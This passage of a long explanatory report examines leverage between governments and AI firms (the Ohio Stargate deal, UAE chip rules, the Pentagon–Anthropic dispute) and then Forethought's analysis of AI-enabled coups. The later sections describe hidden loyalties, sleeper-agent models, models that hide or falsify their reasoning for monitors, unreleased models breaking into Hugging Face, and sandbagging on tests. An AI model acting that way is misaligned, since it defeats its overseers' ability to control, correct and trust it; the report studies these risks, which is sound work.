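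This would be a large sum for a county of about 27,000 people, although some of the workers would live elsewhere. OpenAI and SB Energy have also each promised $40 million for community projects. The cooling system will recirculate its water, and OpenAI expects that after the first filling, the campus will need about as much water as an office building with the same number of workers.

The county would give up tax revenue in return. Under terms that its officials proposed in November, each data centre building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. The company would pay $120 million in instalments by 2029, whether or not any building was running, and then about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation:

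$120 million + (17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million) ≈ $1.5 billion

With only two buildings, the same formula gives about $282 million. The early payments protect the county if the company builds slowly, but most of the $1.5 billion depends on the company completing the full plan. If a new port authority exempted the company's construction materials from sales tax, the company would pay another $300 million as it financed the first, third and fifth buildings. The exemptions would not apply to the power plants or the main transmission facilities.

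Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much property tax would otherwise have been due on the buildings, and the county's summary of the payments does not include that figure. The county commissioners approved the terms on 18 November, hours after officials finalised the document at 1:30 a.m. (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The terms are not binding, and the county has invited public comment before it signs an agreement.

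### Does the deal give the state control?

Public authorities can stop or change much of the project before it is built. The Department of Energy controls part of the land, federal and state agencies issue the permits, and the US president chose the power plants to receive Japanese funding. Because construction will continue until 2032, the developers will need public approvals for years after the first buildings open.

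The government has much less control over what happens inside the campus. The published terms include no public right to use or reserve the computing capacity, inspect or direct the models, or choose OpenAI's customers. OpenAI has promised only an annual report on local hiring, community investment, water and energy. The closest thing to public access is an offer of $100 in credit for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to each of about 844,000 Ohio students for one academic year. The lease and any agreement over the federal land could contain further rights, but Nvidia's filing includes neither document.

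Permission to build the campus therefore does not give the state control over how it is used. The government can still regulate OpenAI through ordinary law, as it could if the company had built entirely on private land with private money, but its contributions to PORTS-Pike have not visibly given it any further power.

Nvidia obtained stronger contractual rights than any public body. The landlord and OpenAI need its written consent to change the lease or the main power agreements, and competitors' systems can be installed only under undisclosed exceptions. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could take over the lease or name the next tenant, subject to conditions it has redacted. It could then decide who gets up to 4.25 GW of IT power, more than twice what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

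## What leverage do governments and AI firms have over each other?

Governments have the most leverage over AI companies while the companies still need a permit, an export licence or a contract, but a company gains leverage when it offers something few others can supply. In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and two courts have since disagreed about whether the government's response was legal. The US government also let the main buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import advanced AI chips without a licence, which helps OpenAI and its partners there.

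| Holder | Form of leverage | Case | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Export licences | Chips for the UAE | Main buyers exempt since July |
| Government | Permits | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Air permit still undecided in November |
| Government | Federal land | PORTS-Pike, Ohio | No published say over how OpenAI uses the campus |
| Government | Purchasing | Exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems | Upheld in September, rehearing sought |
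| Government | Emergency powers | Threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude | The Pentagon chose exclusion instead |
| Government | Shares | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel, agreed in 2025 | Agreement gave no board seat |
| Company | Scarce expertise | Anthropic's Mythos model | Agencies began using it in April |
| Company | Building elsewhere | OpenAI's dropped expansion at Abilene | Microsoft took the site |
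| Company | Political spending | Rival campaign groups | Backers of AI companies fund opposing sides |

### Export licences and the Gulf

An export licence is permission to ship a controlled product to a particular buyer, and the government can attach conditions to it. Akimitsu observes that a state that controls a scarce input exercises its power through licences rather than prices. In 2024, for example, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on condition that G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, cut its ties with Chinese technology firms, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*.

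In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to most countries and agreed with the UAE to build the largest AI campus outside the United States. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to reach 5 GW, including 1 GW for OpenAI's part, Stargate UAE. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and the partners planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. The Cipher Brief reports that the UAE promised "stringent measures" against the diversion of chips, which did not satisfy a group of Democratic senators.

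OpenAI also announced smaller Stargate projects in Norway and Britain in 2025. The US government does not enforce its licence requirement for AI chips sent to those countries, so it has much less control over these projects than it had over the Emirati one.

The US government gave up much of its control over exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may now receive the chips there without a licence.

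| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund | Yes, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes, unless the US government adds them to the list |

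A shipment is exempt only if everyone who will use the chips is on the list. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all listed, so they can equip Stargate UAE without asking for permission again. Anthropic is not listed, and the rule includes no reason for this. The omission may mean little, because Anthropic rents most of its capacity from listed companies.

The exemption also removed conditions that earlier licences had imposed. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that only those licences limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres. A Chinese company could now rent time on chips that it may not be allowed to buy. The US government also has less information about what happens at the sites, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft.

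Sources disagree about what the United States received in return. According to the rule, the UAE has helped American forces in the war with Iran and invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. Leber and colleagues find no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned. To hold them to this, the rule requires G42 and Core42 to become US companies by April 2027 or apply for approval again. That deadline is the main leverage Washington has kept over G42, and it will be weaker if G42 has already imported most of the chips it wants.

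Gulf states also own parts of the AI companies that need their money. Abu Dhabi's MGX, a founding investor in Stargate, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. These minority stakes give the fund no known say over what the models do. Gulf governments also hope that such investments will make Washington more willing to defend them. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* quotes Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies", but describes the idea as untested. Abu Dhabi is also spreading its investments through MGX, which recently put more money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral.

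One connection is personal to the US president. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital dollar issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) recounts. The issuer of such a coin normally keeps the interest on the dollars that back it. At an interest rate of 4%:

$2 billion × 4% = $80 million a year

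The issuer would earn this as long as the coins stayed in circulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The payment gives the president's family a reason to want good relations with MGX, but it does not prove that the family's interests shaped the rule. Military cooperation could also explain the decision.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

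The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

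According to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days from 24 February 2026 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president direct private production for national defence. As the judge noted, the two threats contradict each other because the law applies to companies the country needs, while the label applies to companies that endanger it.

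Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

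The Pentagon's main argument was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that a supplier would never hold "any veto power" over his department, and officials said the company had suggested that commanders phone it for permission to make exceptions. This is a serious objection, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But the limits were only terms in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have known if officers had broken the terms. It also could not alter the model or switch it off once it was running on military systems.

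By the summer the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The military tests each new model before using it, and the California judge found nothing in the record to explain why this testing would not be enough.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

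| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The presidential order, Hegseth's ban and a designation under a military procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | The secretary may weigh the risks of new technology |
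| Next step | Permanent injunction | Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case on 13 October |

The Washington judges found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic argues in its petition that this reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The full court may well take the case. It has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, by Morse's count (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

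For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott that Hegseth announced. Government lawyers had already given up much of that boycott in court by accepting that contractors could use Claude for other work (Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

The boycott was a far stronger threat than the loss of the contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's $9 billion in annualised revenue at the start of 2026. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and the government did not rebut the estimate. A government can always stop buying from a supplier by ordinary means, as Lawfare argued, but it has much more leverage if it can also tell the supplier's other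 customers to leave.

Competition between developers also weakened Anthropic's position, because the government could replace Claude with a model of similar quality. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The government would find it much harder to punish a developer with a large and lasting lead in this way.

### Shares, revenue and the power to compel

The US government has also begun to buy shares in chip companies. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Congress had set aside most of this money for grants, but the administration used it to buy shares instead. The agreement gives the government no board seat and commits it to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the government has a financial stake in Intel but little formal control over it.

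Another arrangement gives the government a share of sales. Also in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. That December, Trump offered to allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of refusal for licences for such chips with case-by-case review. Because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration imposed a 25% import tariff on such chips, which applies when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

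Both sides gain from such an arrangement. Even if Nvidia bore the whole charge, its gross margin of about 75% would leave it half of every $100 of sales:

$100 − $25 (cost of the chips) − $25 (government's share) = $50

Without a licence, neither the government nor the firm would earn anything from the sale. But a government that earns money from licences has a reason to grant them even when its security officials have doubts, which weakens export controls as leverage.

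None of these deals gives the state control over a frontier developer. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic came closer. Carrying it out would have left shareholders owning the company but taken away its choice of whom to serve and on what terms. Proposals for public co-ownership can be much milder. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. The fund would spread the profits, but the developer's executives would keep their power over the models unless the fund's shares carried enough votes to influence the board.

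### What companies can offer or withhold

The government's orders showed how much it relied on Anthropic. Trump told agencies to stop using Claude immediately but allowed the Pentagon and similar users six months to replace it. He also threatened Anthropic, which officials had just described as a danger to national security, with criminal consequences if it did not help during that time.

Officials soon returned to Anthropic, partly because its expertise was valuable to the state and partly because a court had suspended the ban in late March, leaving agencies free to work with the company again. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, available for defensive work. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials, and the press reported around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the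 model.

AI firms' threat to build elsewhere works best against local governments. OpenAI could drop its expansion at Abilene because other places wanted its data centres, and a county that refuses tax exemptions may lose a project to the next county. The threat was weaker against Washington while chips for the Gulf needed a federal licence. In July, the administration exempted eight American companies from that requirement, so they no longer need its permission to build in the Gulf instead of at home. War in the region makes the Gulf less attractive for now.

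Companies and their owners also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Sums that are large for a campaign are small for these donors. Anthropic's donation equals roughly ten hours of its spending on compute and infrastructure, which averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026.

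The groups work against each other, which limits the industry's overall influence. Political spending also cannot protect a company from an angry president, as Anthropic learned two weeks after its donation. But the spending may still influence legislators who would never have heard from voters about AI. That influence is hard to measure because it partly consists of keeping bills from being introduced.

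### How China combines state and private power

China's government has more ways to direct its AI companies, which have fewer ways to resist. Developers must register chatbots and similar services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support state intelligence work. The state can also buy a golden share, a very small stake that carries special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The US government's stake in Intel is ten times as large but gave it no board seat, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to control.

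Most leading Chinese laboratories are private. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded and financed DeepSeek, while Z.ai raised money from both private investors and city governments before going public. State money matters more for chips. In 2024 China created a third national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and in 2025 it helped start a 60 billion yuan AI fund. The state therefore supports many companies at once, and local governments compete to attract them.

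Chinese developers have some leverage over their government because they employ people it cannot easily replace, and because foreign companies' use of their open-weight models gives China influence abroad. But they are short of compute, and both the American and Chinese governments can block their purchases of Nvidia chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from using it. The government evidently put independence from American suppliers ahead of its developers' immediate need for computing power.

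American and Chinese developers differ most in what happens after they refuse a government's terms. Anthropic criticised the US defence secretary in public, sued him and won in one court. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese developer that refused the army's terms could not expect the same. But the existence of formal powers does not show how often officials use them. A Chinese laboratory may make most of its research decisions without instructions, especially if it avoids subjects that the party considers sensitive.

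### Who is capturing whom?

These cases offer limited evidence that the American state is capturing the companies, which would mean that companies were giving up decisions they would otherwise make themselves. Nvidia gave up part of its revenue and Intel sold shares, but neither gave up much control, and OpenAI kept full control over how it will use the federally supported campus in Ohio. Anthropic faced the strongest pressure and did not change its terms. However, the government replaced it with a more willing supplier, so the pressure may have had more effect on the developers that agreed to "all lawful uses" than on Anthropic.

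The opposite reading is that companies are capturing the state. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to gain political power, which it uses to protect its market. The looser export rules for the UAE and China fit this account, since these changes opened markets for large American companies. But capture by the industry as a whole would require the companies to want the same things, and Nvidia argued for chip sales to China while Amodei publicly opposed them. An administration controlled by AI companies would also have been unlikely to try to cut off one of the most successful of them. Some companies have won individual decisions, and good relations with the White House seem to have helped them more than size alone.

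Governments and AI firms can also both gain power at the expense of courts, legislatures and the public. The chip deals best support this view. The UAE rule took effect without a public comment period, and officials classified it as "not significant". The only monetary saving they estimated was $950 a year in paperwork. Congress did not vote on taking a stake in Intel or on collecting a share of chip sales to China. In each case, a few officials and executives exchanged licences or public money for investment, revenue or political support. Senators who objected could do little more than write letters and ask for hearings.

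The Anthropic case fits this view less well, because the conflict brought in the courts and a good deal of the public. Former judges, retired military officers, civil-liberties groups, the industry's main associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side. Outsiders learned about the terms of military AI contracts mainly because of this dispute. When a company and the government agree, neither has a reason to sue, and the terms can stay secret.

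## How could concentrated AI capability become political power?

Governments depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A small group with advanced enough AI might no longer need these people, and could seize power or keep it without wide support. Power could also shift slowly and legally, if human work lost its economic value or if the public came to depend on a few companies for information and services. A seizure of power would require AI well beyond today's, but developers already restrict access to their strongest models.

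Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument about seizing power in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Every ruler needs many people to cooperate, and their ability to refuse limits what the ruler can do.
2. Advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. Developers or commanders could make AI systems obey one person, openly or in secret.
4. A few people could have much stronger AI than everyone else.
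5. Those people could then take control of a state with little human help.

The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons research, hacking and public administration, and that can also control robots. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly exist within five to ten years.

### Why rulers need cooperation

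Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and is in trouble if enough of them refuse to cooperate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government gave up power because discontent was so widespread.

However, a coup does not need the support of most of the armed forces. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a coordination problem. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most try to join the side they expect to win, which depends on what they think the others will do. A minority can succeed if everyone else believes it already has. This also protects established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies.

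An elected leader can also remove the checks on executive power one at a time, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. The end of this process is called an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks established democracies are much less secure against executive coups than against military ones.

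### AI workforces that obey one leader

Forethought estimates how much labour an AI company could command by 2030. If AI systems needed no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, a company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a person:

1 to 10 billion copies × 5 = 5 to 50 billion full-time workers

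The efficiency assumption is very uncertain, and elsewhere Forethought refers more loosely to "millions or billions" of copies. But even a few million copies would outnumber the 1.5 million people that 80,000 Hours says it takes to run Amazon.

Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, so it does not expect them to obey leaders blindly by default. But leaders could use their authority to resist that pressure. A president who commands the armed forces can reasonably insist that military systems follow presidential orders. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. In a war or other emergency, officials might deploy systems before anyone has settled these questions. Davidson adds that current US law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

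The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early, mild version of this problem, since only a contract held officers to Anthropic's limits. A human soldier can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system would do so only if its developer had trained it to. That training would give the developer some say over military decisions, which Defense Secretary Hegseth objected to. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse illegal orders but acknowledges that people may not trust a machine to judge hard cases.

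A common objection is that armies and ministries adopt new technology too slowly for a leader to replace their staff with it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects of AI more than progress in the technology will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They still consider AI important and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who want to keep institutions as they are.

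If they are right, courts, legislatures and the public would have years to notice a leader automating the army and to object. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that officials can be replaced at all. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They regard large models, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way of reorganising relations among people, and they expect the results to be messy.

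Forethought replies that military competition would push armies to automate faster than they would like, and that a coup would not require a fully automated army. Davidson suggests that 10% of a country's military systems could be enough if they were loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

Slow adoption also protects the public only if everyone adopts AI slowly. AI companies use their own models first, without a procurement process. If courts and regulators took ten years to adopt tools that a developer used within weeks, the developer's advantage over them would grow. The objection is therefore strong against scenarios that begin with an automated army or civil service, but weaker against those in which a few people have better AI than everyone else.

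### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the law but secretly works for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is most likely to arrange this, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. The loyalty could start in systems that the company uses only internally. If those systems helped to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached products that a government or army had bought and tested.

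Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a particular condition occurs. Forethought calls today's versions basic and easy to discover. Building a hidden goal into a leading model would also take a lot of technical work, so other employees would probably notice. This protection would weaken if AI systems did most AI research, because an executive could then order the work without involving other people.

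The risk from hidden loyalties depends largely on whether methods for detecting them keep up with methods for concealing them. Forethought expects both to improve. But an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it is auditing, and may not have access to the company's training data or the inner workings of its models.

A person who ordered such a system would also run a serious risk, because a model that can deceive everyone else for its owner may be able to deceive its owner too, and might keep any power it seized. According to 80,000 Hours, fear of this could discourage people from using AI to take power. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives some grounds for that fear. Her sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

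Forethought agrees that nobody is likely to attempt a coup with an AI that is obviously disobedient. But if an AI hid its goals well enough, its owner might trust it, and the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. The risk of betrayal therefore deters only those who recognise it. It is also little comfort to the public, who would lose their say in government whether the coup's leader or the AI ended up in charge.

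### How access narrows twice

AI systems with hidden or open loyalties are most dangerous when governments and armies use them widely. Exclusive access to strong AI is dangerous even without such use, because a small group could use it privately for strategy, persuasion or research. If everyone had the same tools, opponents could use them to respond.

Forethought expects access to the most capable AI to narrow first at the level of projects, with fewer of them able to build it. Rising costs could force some developers to give up, AI-automated research could put the leader far ahead, and a government could merge several developers into one project. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the results on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions. This doesn't measure how far behind the other developers are.

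The remaining projects would probably not share everything they had. They would have good reason to keep hacking and weapons research from the public, and they already use new models internally for months before release. These delays matter more when progress is faster. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, a six-month delay would leave the public behind by as much progress as now takes five years.

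Access could then narrow again inside the leading project. Many employees can now use the newest models, including "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, a company might restrict these versions to fewer people. Its chief executive could demand an exemption, and so could a head of state on grounds of national security. Automation would also narrow access, because researchers whose work was automated would no longer need it. Senior people could also direct more compute to their own work, which would let them run more copies of a model and have far more AI labour than colleagues with access to the same model.

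A small group might also hide how capable its models were. When Forethought wrote about this, developers had no duty to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally. A model with a hidden loyalty could even deliberately do badly on tests.

Competition might stop this process at the first stage. If several projects have models of similar strength, each can check the others' systems, and governments can buy from more than one supplier. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater with one leading project, but doesn't think several projects would remove it. Competitors can't control who inside a company may use an unreleased model. Competition can also make it easier for a government to bypass a company that refuses its terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

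### What developers already hold back

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found the models difficult or even impossible to control. Some people at the companies and elsewhere in the field were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others were debating whether to train new ones at all.

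These sources are anonymous, and employees who want more caution may stress the danger. But other evidence supports their claim that the unreleased models are stronger. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

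Restricting a model for good safety reasons can also concentrate access to it. In 2026, unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that had seen its own model do this would have good reason not to give it to millions of customers, but a few people inside the company would then have a tool that everyone outside lacked.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some people favour a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and customers use them through products for business, science or mathematics. Many people would benefit from a model's work, but the developer would decide which uses to offer.

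Anthropic has also tried selective release. On 9 November 2026 it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives more people access to the full capabilities than if Anthropic had kept them to itself, but the company still chooses who gets them.

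A selective release can be compatible with Forethought's advice to give powerful hacking capabilities first to those who protect critical systems. The risk of a coup is greatest when only one person or group has access to a dangerous capability. Sharing it with several independent organisations reduces that risk without making the capability available to every criminal. The protection is weaker if the approved organisations aren't really independent, or if executives have stronger models that no outsider can use.

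### Routes through institutions

Forethought describes several ways someone could take control of a state using AI that is loyal to them or that only they can access. Each would require some institution to fail.

| Route | Who might take it | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Automated forces that obey one person | Head of state or senior officer | Legal limits on military command |
| Hidden loyalty in military systems | Head of an AI company | The military's testing of what it buys |
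| Hacking of military systems | A group with a large lead in cyber capabilities | The security of systems that share the same weaknesses |
| Secret build-up of a private force | Head of an AI company, or an official | Oversight of weapons research and factories |
| Executive coup | Head of state | Courts, the legislature and independent officials |
| Military coup with AI help | Senior officers | Soldiers' independent sources of advice |

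An executive coup requires the least new technology, since leaders have managed it without AI, but AI could help. A leader with exclusive access to it would have better advice than any opponent on elections, alliances and gaps in the law. Cheap AI labour would also let a government fully use powers it now lacks the staff to exercise. It could watch many more people, for example, or search for minor offences by its opponents and prosecute only those. It would no longer need the officials who now refuse such work or report it to the press.

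The idea that a company could secretly build a private force is more speculative. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its research and then its factories until it can make weapons faster than the government can respond. Large industrial projects such as Stargate's campuses are hard to hide today, and officials can delay them by refusing land or permits. Forethought thinks AI could make construction much faster and replace the workers who might report it. Even then, the factories would need land and electricity, so governments would have some chance to notice them.

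The routes can also support each other. An executive whose AI systems openly obeyed him could use them to build hidden loyalties into products for the army. A president with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it how to get obedient systems approved.

### Slower routes to power

Political power can become concentrated without anyone breaking the law. Hadshar's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours includes economic change and control over information as possible causes, alongside the seizure of power. The experts consulted for the profile disagree about which matters most.

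#### The falling value of work

Workers have bargaining power because employers and governments need them. If AI did most work more cheaply, wages could fall and more income would go to the owners of AI systems, data centres and other capital. Governments would also have less reason to care about citizens' welfare, since healthy and educated people would no longer be the main source of tax revenue. Forethought compares AI revenue to the "resource curse" in some oil-rich countries, where governments get their revenue from oil and are less accountable to taxpayers.

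The timing of this is very uncertain. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all occupations by 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from their wording. The survey also predates the advances of 2026. Elections would still give citizens influence after their work had lost its value, although lobbying and misinformation could weaken that influence.

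An AI company might even grow larger than the rest of the world economy. If one reached 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion a year, its size compared with the rest of the world would then change as follows:

company ÷ rest of world after t years = (1 ÷ 99) × (company's growth factor ÷ rest's growth factor)ᵗ

If the company doubled in size every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would match the rest of the world combined after about seven years and have 99% of the total after 14. At 20% a year, matching the rest would take 30 years. These growth rates are invented, and 80,000 Hours itself considers this route speculative. A company that sells useful services makes its customers richer, and governments can tax it or break it up. To outgrow the world, it would need a long monopoly as well as very fast growth.

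#### Control over information

People can resist a concentration of power only if they know about it and can organise. 80,000 Hours suggests several ways in which AI could make this harder. Companies could keep their strongest models secret, or events could move too quickly for anyone without good AI to follow. People might also rely on AI advisers that slightly favour the company that built them, whether by design or because the company never checked for bias. A group with superior AI could also run a separate lobbying campaign aimed at each member of a legislature.

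80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three dangers and doubts it could concentrate power to an extreme degree on its own. People may already be good at resisting persuasion, and competing AI advisers could expose each other's bias. Hidden bias would be most dangerous if a few companies supplied most of the advice and nobody else had a model good enough to check that advice.

#### Dependence on one supplier

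A government that runs many services on one company's AI gives that company influence over all of them. Forethought warns that if a single project supplied the state, any hidden loyalty or security flaw in its systems would reach every agency that used them, including the armed forces. Even an honest supplier with secure systems could raise its prices or insist on new terms, and officials could hardly refuse if the staff who used to do the work had left.

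The Pentagon avoided this position because it could replace Claude. Replacing a supplier would be harder if its systems handled benefit claims, tax records and hospital appointments at once, and if no other company's model were good enough.

A fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours shows how a government's dependence on a company's AI could become political power. In it, a company called Apex supplies AI to the council that oversees American AI development. Apex's systems eventually draft most of the council's proposals, assess the options and decide what information its members see. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict that doing so would be disastrous, and the proposal fails. The officials who could stop Apex get their advice from its products, so the company never has to break up the council or defy an order.

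### How likely do experts think this is?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

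For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable measures.

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe | With practical measures |
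|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophe from centralised power runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so its exact rank among these risks is uncertain. The experts expected practical measures to remove more than half of the danger from competition, but less than two-fifths of the danger from centralised power. One participant explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and that technical fixes alone cannot easily reverse this.

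The study's definition of centralised power includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused comparable intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A full payout on Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus would cost $105 billion, enough to meet the financial threshold.

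The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and each risk had 34 to 163 raters, all specialists in that risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

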